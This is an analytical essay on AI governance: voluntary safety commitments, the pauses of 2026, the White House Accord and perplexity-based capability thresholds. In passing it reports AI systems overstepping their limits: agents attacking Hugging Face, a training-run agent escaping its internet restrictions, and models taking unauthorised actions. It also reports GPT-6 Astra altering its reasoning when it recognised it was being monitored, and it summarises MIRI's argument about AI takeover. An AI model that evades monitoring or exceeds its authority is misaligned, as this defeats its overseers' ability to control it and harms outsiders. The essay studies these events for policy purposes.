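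Small open-weight developers can build capable models without earning much. Mozilla estimated in September that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. A revenue threshold could therefore exempt a company that publishes a dangerous model. A capability threshold would cover that company, but would also make it pay the fixed cost of compliance.

Public money could pay for the tests, and testers could examine each model with its safeguards removed. The tests might show that some models are too dangerous to publish. According to BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, Cohere and several Silicon Valley companies have signed a letter opposing restrictions on open-source models, and Amodei agrees with them that open-weight models strengthen competition. I see no threshold, whether based on revenue or ability,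 that would satisfy both the letter's signatories and someone who thinks a published model could help cause a catastrophe.

### The case for speed

The Trump administration has argued that competition between companies produces the progress it wants. In September 2025 Gail Slater, then the Justice Department's antitrust chief, called competition a prerequisite for innovation. In *Assistant Attorney General Gail Slater Delivers Keynote*, she cited Google's illegal search monopoly as a warning, saying it had frozen the market and held back innovation for more than a decade. Her acting successor, Omeed Assefi, wanted America to be "a giant in the AI space globally" without unlawful collaboration between companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). President Trump rejected the September calls for restraint partly because he thought restrictions could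 weaken the United States against China.

An agreement to slow down would do harm if it delayed new medicines or better defences against cyberattacks. How much harm depends on the agreement. Mowshowitz argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most of the employees who signed July's petition want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents want it to, but want to prevent a sudden acceleration far beyond that pace. Gould and Bostock's estimate for Amodei's waiting period also suggests that the harm would be modest. A rule that allowed much more time for safety work would also delay more of the benefits.

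Mark Zuckerberg thinks each company can set a safe pace by itself. In a post on 15 September, he wrote that people will not want agents that ignore their wishes, and that companies face heavy liability if their models cause harm. He added that Meta had delayed its Muse model by several months for safety and security work. Jensen Huang of Nvidia also expects the market to hold companies accountable, and regards safety as an engineering problem more than a legal one, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

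The delay, which Meta itself reported, is some evidence that a developer can be careful without waiting for its rivals. Customers give companies a reason to make models that follow instructions, but this does much less to protect outsiders such as Hugging Face, which was not buying anything from OpenAI when OpenAI's agents attacked it. Liability helps protect outsiders, but a company cannot pay more than everything it owns, so beyond that point a worse accident costs it nothing more. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but insufficient by itself, and Amodei agrees.

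### When every developer makes the same mistake

Zuckerberg also wants a wider variety of outside evaluators. Gomez's history of credit ratings shows why variety might matter, although he uses it mainly to criticise barriers to entry. When a few approved assessors make the same error, everyone who relies on them is wrong at once. If all developers had to use one safety test, a flaw it missed could reach every frontier model.

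Suppose five developers have models with the same dangerous flaw, any one test has a 10% chance of missing it, and separate tests fail independently.

| How the developers test | Chance that at least one releases a flawed model | Chance that all five do |
|---|---|---|
| One common test | 10% | 10% |
| Five separate tests, with private results | 41% | 0.001% |
| Five separate tests, with any warning stopping all five | 0.001% | 0.001% |

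Separate tests make it much less likely that all five developers will be wrong at once, but more likely that at least one will be. If a model is dangerous enough, a single release could cause a disaster. The argument from diversity therefore works best when developers share what they find and act on each other's warnings, which requires a joint rule.

Real tests are less independent than these, because developers use similar methods and hire people with similar training. A sensible arrangement would set a common minimum and require additional tests by assessors who use different methods. The additional tests would be especially useful if the first common threshold were based on monitorability, as OpenAI wants, because without them every developer might come to depend on the same way of reading a model's reasoning.

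### Approval for scaling that nobody can make safe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, thinks no safety standard available today could justify building superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI set out the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In outline:

1. Developers train a model by rewarding what it does. They cannot write its goals into it directly, or read them reliably afterwards.
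2. A model that behaves well in training may have goals that merely happen to produce good behaviour there. Those goals could lead it to act very differently once it is more capable and has more options.
3. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without people interfering. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would therefore have reasons to take control and prevent anyone from correcting it.
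4. People could not learn from this failure and try again, because the first one might kill everyone.

If this is right, a standard that lets developers continue after passing certain tests would approve work that the tests cannot show to be safe. It could also make things worse by reassuring legislators, investors and employees who might otherwise object.

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra show how a test score can improve while the test becomes harder to trust. On one internal benchmark, Astra behaved in a misaligned way 3.4% of the time, compared with 18.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor, and the model sometimes recognised that it was being watched and changed its explanations, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI says Astra still struggles to hide its reasoning during complex tasks. These results are evidence of a weakness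 in current methods, but they are far from proving that nobody could find better ones.

Zvi Mowshowitz makes a related criticism of Amodei. Anthropic hopes to start a "race to the top", in which its good practices pressure other companies to copy them. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic is also racing towards superintelligence to stay influential, which encourages others to do the same, and that the standard it sets is still "woefully inadequate". He adds that a company could set a good example from second place.

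Mowshowitz had also disagreed with Amodei about the danger itself. In an earlier essay, Amodei allowed that AI might advance slowly, or that some or all of the risks might never materialise even if it advanced quickly. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz accepted that progress might be slow, but thought it unreasonable to think today's worries might not materialise at all as capabilities advanced.

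Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* criticised Amodei's former plan to start with transparency laws and add binding rules later. It pointed out that California took almost three years after ChatGPT's launch to pass a fairly light transparency law, while Amodei thought stricter rules might be needed in less than a year. By June he had come to support binding rules, which answers part of this criticism. His November principles still assume that developers will keep building more capable systems, stopping when safety falls behind.

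### A halt instead of standards

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controllably, and the public strongly supported building it. Signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The statement did not specify which training runs should stop.

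MIRI's proposal does. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues describe a coalition led by the United States and China. It would work roughly as follows:

- Members ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and monitor smaller ones above 10²². The ban would start at a hundredth of the level at which SB 53 begins to apply.
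- They keep track of AI chips and check how people use them. Even a group of chips equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a common chip for training AI, would come under monitoring.
- They prohibit research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify.
- People keep access to current AI applications that are safe.

The limits on research are necessary because better training methods can produce the same capability with less computation. They are also the most intrusive part, since governments would have to stop some scientists from pursuing or publishing ideas. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

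Supporters of common standards can reply that a strict standard would also stop development if MIRI is right. Under OpenAI's proposal, for example, all developers would have to stop at the first threshold if none could demonstrate sufficient safeguards. The two positions differ in practice because MIRI doubts that companies or governments would set a test that everyone might fail. The FRONTIER Act partly supports that doubt, since its verifiers would weigh a model's expected benefits against its catastrophic risk.

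A halt would also need some of the same oversight as a standard. Inspectors have to know how large a training run is and what a developer is doing with its chips, and embedded evaluators could start learning this now. Bengio signed the superintelligence statement and later accepted the practical case for Hassabis's voluntary tests, provided they led to mandatory ones. These positions are consistent if he sees standards as a step towards control over the technology, though that step could fail if politicians treated it as the whole solution.

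Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Whether a halt is feasible depends heavily on the United States and China. If a halt were impossible, a weaker standard might be the best option, but that would not make it safe.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

Ferguson's prediction that regulation would keep out new competitors can be tested. SB 53 had been in force for more than seven months when he described competition among developers as ferocious. This is mild evidence that disclosure requirements that exempt smaller developers leave competition intact, but it is little guide to the effects of expensive audits or an agreement to slow down. Researchers could learn more by tracking how many companies enter the market, and how much they spend on compliance, as stricter laws take effect.

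Zuckerberg's claim that companies will be careful enough without joint rules and MIRI's claim that current methods cannot control a superintelligence are both empirical. MIRI's is harder to check because the decisive test would require building a superintelligence. People have to judge it from weaker evidence, such as whether methods for monitoring today's models keep working as capabilities grow. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* sets aside readers who dismiss the risk of losing control, because they will naturally think it silly to make sacrifices to prevent it. Much of the argument over joint rules is a disagreement about that risk.

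Even people who agreed on the risk could disagree about how much delay to accept. Suppose a one-year delay would cause six million deaths by postponing medical advances. With about eight billion people alive, it would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.075 percentage points, or about 1 in 1,300. These numbers are invented and evidence could change them, but evidence could not settle whether to count people not yet born, which strengthens the case for delay, or to give priority to people already ill, which weakens it.

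Who has the right to decide is also a question of values. Someone could expect OpenAI and Anthropic to write good rules and still agree with Gomez that they have no right to write them for everyone else. The superintelligence statement goes further by requiring public support even after scientists agree that the technology is safe. Bringing governments and civil society into the standards process, as Brookings recommends, would address much of Gomez's complaint but would not meet the statement's condition, because the public might not want anyone to build superintelligence at all.

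## Whether companies keep safety promises under competition

A standards body, a common threshold or an agreed pause would depend on companies keeping their promises, at least until a law required them to. Frontier developers have been making joint safety promises to governments since July 2023, and they have been better at keeping promises to publish something than promises to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic both left themselves room to abandon their written commitments to hold back, but both then held back in 2026, mostly for weeks at a time.

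### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to attack their own models in search of dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and report publicly on what their models could do. They meant to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues, but none of the promises required them to slow down.

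In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 company-question pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

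| Company | Share of the 30 points |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon, Meta | 67% |
| IBM | 53% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | 50% |
| Cohere | 43% |
| Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI | 37% |
| Apple | 13% |

The companies' average score was about 53%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, but this doesn't show that membership made them more careful. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earliest signatories, who also scored well, already worked in ways that fitted the promises when they signed.

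The companies did worst on protecting their model weights. Eleven of the 16 got no points, and only Anthropic described a programme to detect threats from its own staff. The paper gives the average score for this promise as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits its scores for individual companies. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

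Some of the high scores are less impressive than they look. The companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because half of them made no models that generate either and got the points automatically. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to attract customers.

A low score can also mislead, because Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed. A company might protect its model weights well but not say how, since the details could help a thief. The study is therefore better evidence of how open companies are than of how they behave. It also doesn't show what the companies would have done without the promises.

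A safety promise is easier to check when it includes a number. In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years, to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided close to that amount and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. OpenAI also needs computing power to build and sell better models, so this promise competed directly with its business in a way that publishing a report does not.

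### What companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and four more joined later. They agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to state in them which risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

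This is stricter than anything in the White House commitments, but each company chose its own thresholds. By March 2025, METR counted 12 companies that had published a framework. xAI, now SpaceXAI, had only a draft ready for the Paris summit, and the draft did not apply to models the company was already developing. The final version followed in August 2025.

Lily Stelling and colleagues (2025) graded the 12 frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, using 65 criteria from risk management in industries where accidents can kill many people. The frameworks scored between 8% and 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Nearly all the frameworks did not specify the capability thresholds at which development would pause.

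Those companies had produced the document the Seoul promise required, but left out much of what an outsider would need to tell whether they were keeping the rest of the promise. If a company never says when it would stop, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it has failed to do so.

Google and its critics later disagreed over what the wording of the Seoul commitments required. Google released an experimental version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025, weeks before it published a report on the model's safety. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its commitments, in a letter organised by PauseAI. Google maintained that it was honouring them, and no one was responsible for settling the dispute.

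The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index covers more than these two sets of promises. For its December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight developers on 35 indicators. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies got grades in the D range. No company got above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so it has a view on what an adequate plan would look like, but the panel gave the grades. The grades predate all the pauses of 2026.

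### Two promises with exits

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause scaling whenever its models' abilities outgrew its capacity to make them safe. This was the clearest promise to stop that any developer had made. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, a change Semafor reported under the headline "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development". Anthropic promised instead to publish roadmaps for its safety work and reports on its models' risks.

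A respectable argument for the new condition is that if Anthropic stopped while an equally capable but less careful rival kept going, the world might get the same dangerous model slightly later from a worse company. But the condition could release Anthropic from pausing in almost every realistic case. Amodei wrote in November that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz reported. If a few months do not count as a significant lead, Anthropic will seldom have one.

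The change is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's commitment in Seoul not to develop a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the company's thresholds. That commitment made no exception for companies without a lead over their competitors.

When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

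Anthropic's policy of October 2024 had a similar provision in a footnote. While both provisions were in force, each company could have relaxed its safeguards in response to the other, or to a third company that was careless first. Each would have judged for itself what counted as comparable. This is roughly the outcome in the two-developer example when companies prefer caution but do not trust each other.

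OpenAI's clause makes most sense for misuse. Someone who can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model gains little from a second model's help. The clause makes less sense for accidents, because the company's agents would have done the same damage to Hugging Face however careless OpenAI's rivals were.

Both companies published these changes, which at least let outsiders object. Amodei has since made a less formal promise, writing in November that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that if Anthropic "ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Anthropic alone would decide whether its belief had changed.

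### The pauses and delays of 2026

The written promises suggest that neither company would hold back alone for long, but their actions in 2026 were somewhat better. The table is in rough date order. Everything in it comes from the companies or their executives, except the shelved release, which the Wall Street Journal reported.

| What the company held back | How long | Stated reason | Known cost |
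|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: general release of Mythos | February to June | Danger to the public | By Amodei's estimate, much of a lead of several months |
| Anthropic: some training of unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Models' unauthorised actions in tests | Unknown |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks in August | Security after the Hugging Face attack | Unknown |
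| Meta: release of Muse | Several months | Safety and security work | Unknown |
| OpenAI: training and evaluation of its most capable models | From September, with no length given | Safety and security work | "Real", but without a figure |
| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | From its planned date in October | The model did not reliably stay within its authority | Unknown |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Security of weights and quality of alignment | Six weeks or more in the race |

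OpenAI's pause in August covered only the reinforcement learning that prepares models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra*. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

The September pause suggests that two weeks had not been enough. According to the Press Trust of India, OpenAI reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. That was 23 days after the large run restarted. OpenAI stopped the affected run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. It promised to resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

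OpenAI described this pause in November as having come "at a real competitive cost". It gave no figure and did not say how long the pause lasted. Without the length, even a rough estimate of what OpenAI gave up is impossible.

OpenAI then dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, after the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do in internal tests, according to Reuters' summary of the Wall Street Journal's report on 28 September.

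Anthropic had also paused some training during the summer, after two incidents that it reported in late July. In one, its Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic was the second leading developer to reveal such a pause. According to Anthropic's post of 31 August, the pause in training covered only its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. Anthropic also temporarily stopped outside cyber evaluations.

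All three of these training pauses followed an accident. The delay that Amodei announced on 30 November is different, if his account is right. He wrote that no security incident, or credible concern about one, prompted it, and that Anthropic would postpone the training further if necessary. One of his two main reasons for the delay was to secure the model's weights, the area where companies had done worst on their White House promises.

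### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its share prospectus on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay. According to Tech Trenches, a newsletter that is highly critical of the company, the prospectus already disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next base model by more than a month. Anthropic's stated reason was to better protect the weights from theft.

The passage appeared among the risk factors, where a company warns investors about what could hurt it. Anthropic added that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue.

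A company that makes a materially false statement in a US prospectus can be liable to investors who lose money. That liability makes the delay better supported than any of the other training pauses, and even Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic moved something. But nobody outside the company saw the original date in November, and outsiders may not see the run begin in January. Anthropic also decides when the security and alignment work is finished. METR had people inside Anthropic until 29 October, so the company could in principle have shown them the old and new schedules.

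Outsiders can confirm a delayed release more easily, but only partly. Everyone could see that Mythos was not on general sale in the spring, but they had to take Anthropic's word that the company could have sold it then.

Tech Trenches also notes that Anthropic's warnings have often come close to a product launch or a financing event. Amodei's September essay appeared ten days before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, and his November essay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading. This is weaker evidence of deliberate timing than it seems, because Anthropic had so many such events. Between 1 September and 30 November it released Opus 5.5, filed its prospectus, released two more models on the same day and listed its shares. About 77% of the days in those three months fell within 11 days of at least one of these events, so an essay published on a random day would probably have looked suspicious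 too.

### How long restraint lasts, and what it costs

Among training pauses of known length, the shortest lasted two weeks and the longest would last about six weeks or somewhat more if Anthropic keeps to its plan. Release delays were longer, about four months for Mythos and several months for Muse.

One likely reason is that delaying a release weakens a company's technical position less than stopping training does. The company loses sales during a delay, but its researchers can often keep using the model and developing the next one. If it stops training, its rivals can also catch up technically. Companies therefore seem most willing to delay releases, the kind of restraint that does least about dangers inside the company, such as the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

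Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", and by his own measure it could be. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up almost half of its lead. If it led by one month, the delay would put it about two weeks behind.

That figure is the most the delay should cost unless Anthropic extends it, and the real cost may well be lower. Anthropic can use the same chips in the meantime to improve or run other models, and its researchers can improve the design of the training run before it starts. The delay also has not affected this year's products. Opus 5.5 came out in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, although Anthropic is holding back some newer models from general release until it has better filters against misuse. Any cost will come in 2027, when the next model reaches customers later than it might have.

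Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. The rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, because funds that track MSCI's global indexes had to buy the stock that day as MSCI added it.

Mythos is the best example of a company showing restraint at the risk of losing ground to competitors. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding it back. In his November essay, he claimed more broadly that Anthropic had given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead "at many points" to follow its mission. He is not neutral, but a company about to sell shares has some reason not to exaggerate how much business it turns away.

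Competition doesn't prevent all restraint. OpenAI began its September pause within days of Anthropic releasing a new flagship model, with no assurance that anyone else would stop. In the simplest version of the two-developer example, a company in that position always goes fast.

OpenAI had good selfish reasons to stop until its controls worked. It had just been through a public embarrassment, and another attack by its agents could have brought lawsuits, lost customers or a government order. So I would not conclude from this case that companies will slow down for the public's benefit. This fits the record of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which did better on accidents than on pollution.

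A harder test would be for a company that had suffered no accident to pause for six months or a year while a rival overtook it. No episode in the table comes close to that. The table also includes only restraint that someone disclosed or leaked, and companies rarely announce when they considered pausing and decided against it.

### The White House Accord

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, during OpenAI's troubles. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding.

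The companies agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training as well as deployment. They also ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
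3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

The first layer improves on rules that begin at release, because it covers the kind of testing and training during which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped. But the signatories set no capability threshold and did not agree to slow down or stop under any stated conditions. They also did not appoint a common auditor or choose a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They will meet regularly to work out standards and best practices.

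Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". That is fair about the speed of development, but it understates the importance of the external auditor, which would be new for some of the six companies if they gave it proper access. The signatories also accepted that turning the steps into law later might make sense.

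On 4 October, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Members of this task force met the six companies on 3 December to discuss how to carry out the accord. The White House then announced deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) and the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), both quote from its statement:

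| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team and hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls that monitor alignment and stop models from entering systems unexpectedly |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for their controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance |

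Each company's plan for its technical controls is due by the end of December. The passages that CNA and Sputnik quote include no common deadline for the controls themselves. The minimum standards due in January are internal, so the six companies could all meet the deadline with different standards.

Wang and colleagues concluded from the 2023 commitments that promises should be precise, suited to the particular companies making them, and open to public verification. The accord does better than its predecessor on the first two because it has dates and concentrates on a few companies that train powerful models. It is not much better on verification. Anyone will be able to tell whether a company has announced an auditor, but the audit reports go to the board, and the four layers do not require the company to publish them.

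Some of the promises may also change very little. Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators before it signed. Five of the six signatories also made the White House commitments in 2023, and those five scored between 50% and 83%. SpaceXAI did not make those commitments, and because its framework was late, it has the most to do to show that it will keep its promises.

A company can therefore keep every dated promise in the accord and still build its next model as fast as it likes, so the accord is a poor test of whether companies keep promises under competition. The accord could still be useful, because an auditor hired in December might find a problem that the company would fix to avoid having to explain it to its board.

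### The Paris call

The companies that signed the Paris call in November accepted more demanding terms, at least on paper. They agreed to allow some independent testing and give early warnings of danger. They also agreed to shut down their systems when something went badly wrong, "to prevent cascading systemic risks", according to BetaKit. Such shutdowns could be expensive. OpenAI and Anthropic can cite their own pauses as evidence that they might do it, but they paused training and testing, not products that customers were paying for.

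Six governments signed the call: Canada, France, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and Bahrain. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The call remains open to new signatories, but nobody has explained who would decide that a system had to be shut down, or what would happen to a company that refused.

The absences matter most for the promise to shut down a model in an emergency. Under the White House Accord, compliance affects all six companies similarly, and none of them loses much by it. Under the Paris call, OpenAI could shut down a model and lose customers to Google the same day. It might do so anyway if the danger were obvious and the model were its own, but if the evidence were ambiguous, it would have a strong incentive to wait for more.

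## Whether a common capability threshold can be measured

Suppose two developers with equally capable models agree to stop scaling at a score of 75. If one company's test gives 80 and the other's gives 70, the agreement stops the first company and lets the second continue. A shared threshold therefore needs a measure that gives equally capable models the same score at every company. The score also has to be available before the model does any damage, and it should be hard for a developer to change the score without changing what the model can do.

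OpenAI proposes perplexity as a measure and wants developers to use it "alongside other evaluations". Perplexity is easy to calculate, but two companies can calculate it correctly and get different values for equally good models.

### How perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each point in a text, the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. To measure perplexity, a tester runs the model on text it has not seen before and records *p*, the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens:

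perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*)

The tester averages the logarithms of the probabilities, reverses the sign and undoes the logarithm. The result is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model was choosing between each time. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.8, the text's joint probability is their product, 0.01. The perplexity is 0.01 to the power of −1/4, or about 3.16.

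Another company's model might cut the same text into two longer tokens and also give it a joint probability of 0.01. The two models predict the text equally well, but the second model's perplexity is 0.01 to the power of −1/2, which is 10. The perplexities differ only because the models use different tokenisers, the software that cuts text into tokens.

OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, which is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right token. Hindustan Times and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* list several of the scores Pachocki published in November. The last column of this table converts each score into the geometric mean of *p*.

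| Base model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | 0.819 | 2.27 | 44% |
| The OpenAI model that began making mathematical breakthroughs | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

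A change of tokeniser can hide differences this small. If one model scores 0.70, an equally good model that cuts the text into 8% fewer tokens will score 0.76. One would be in the range that worries Pachocki, and the other would appear well short of it.

This may already affect OpenAI's own graph. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older tokeniser than GPT-4o, and thezvi mentions a concern that the scores do not correct for the change. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits using only a small amount of test text.

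### Bits per byte, and what it leaves open

Scoring models per byte instead of per token is a good solution to the tokeniser problem. A byte is a fixed unit of stored text, and an ordinary English letter takes up one. The tester adds up −log₂ *p* for the whole text and divides by its length in bytes. In the example, a joint probability of 0.01 comes to 6.64 bits however the model splits the text. If the text is 20 bytes long, both models score 0.33 bits per byte.

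Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggested this measure for future comparisons between companies. He could compare MAI-2 Base directly with OpenAI's models only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokeniser and had permission to use its test text. He called that access "a special case", according to thezvi, and said the industry would need other test texts too.

Choosing the test text is harder than changing the unit. OpenAI's main test text is a fixed snapshot of its own code, so a model trained heavily on code should do better on it than an equally capable model trained mostly on medical papers. In remarks quoted in Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki acknowledged that developers use different test texts and mixtures of training data, but he thinks they could find ways to compare their models if they made transparency a goal.

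Developers would also have to keep the test text out of the training data. If 5% of the text leaked and a model memorised that part perfectly, its log-perplexity would fall by 5%, from 0.76 to about 0.72, with no gain in general ability. OpenAI can reduce this risk by keeping its text private, but outsiders then cannot reproduce its figures, as Infocom notes in summarising a TechCrunch report.

Developers could instead use text written after all the models had finished training. Testers would need new text regularly, and would have to rerun an older model on each new batch to check whether the batch was harder than the last. This is feasible if an outside body holds the text.

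A more serious problem is that perplexity measures only the base model, before reinforcement learning teaches it to reason step by step. Pachocki conceded that this reasoning does not lower perplexity, although it drastically increases what a model can do.

Base-model scores can miss large gains in capability. The base models of OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, and thezvi concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later training and reasoning. METR's time horizon measures how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In METR's January 2026 table, it rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 to 214 minutes for GPT-5. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a perplexity limit slightly beyond GPT-4, it might not have stopped any of this progress.

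Pachocki also conceded that perplexity does not correspond to any particular danger. O'Shei (2026) objected in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that perplexity cannot show what an agent will do with access to other software. OpenAI's mathematical results do not settle this, because its models were improving in many ways when they reached 0.76. Pachocki did not predict which abilities would appear at which scores, and he does not know what will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. A perplexity limit would therefore be a precaution against unknown abilities, and developers would need other tests for the known ones.

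Even deciding how far apart to set successive limits would be difficult. Text is never fully predictable, so log-perplexity has a floor above zero, but nobody knows where it is. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 38% of the error above the floor if the floor were 0.60, but only 13% if it were 0.30. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no scale on which one extra point always means the same improvement. Benchmarks can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much. Such a ranking is enough to enforce an existing limit, but it gives negotiators little help in deciding where to set the next one.

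A great advantage of perplexity is that developers can often predict it. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI described forecasting the model's final score on internal code from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. A developer could therefore see that a planned training run was likely to cross a limit and change the plan before spending the money, which tests of finished models do not allow.

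### Training compute

Existing laws mostly use the amount of calculation that goes into training, with thresholds of 10²⁵ calculations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California.

A common estimate of the calculations needed for the first stage of training is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is nine times the EU's threshold and just below California's. California's law also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

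Compute is the easiest of these measures to compare between companies, because it does not depend on a test text or a tokeniser. Developers can also estimate it before training begins. But they keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations to train today could be matched with 10²⁵ in a little over two years' time.

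A law could lower its compute threshold on a schedule to account for more efficient training, but it is hard to know how quickly. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every five to 14 months or so. After two years, the right threshold could therefore be about three to 28 times lower.

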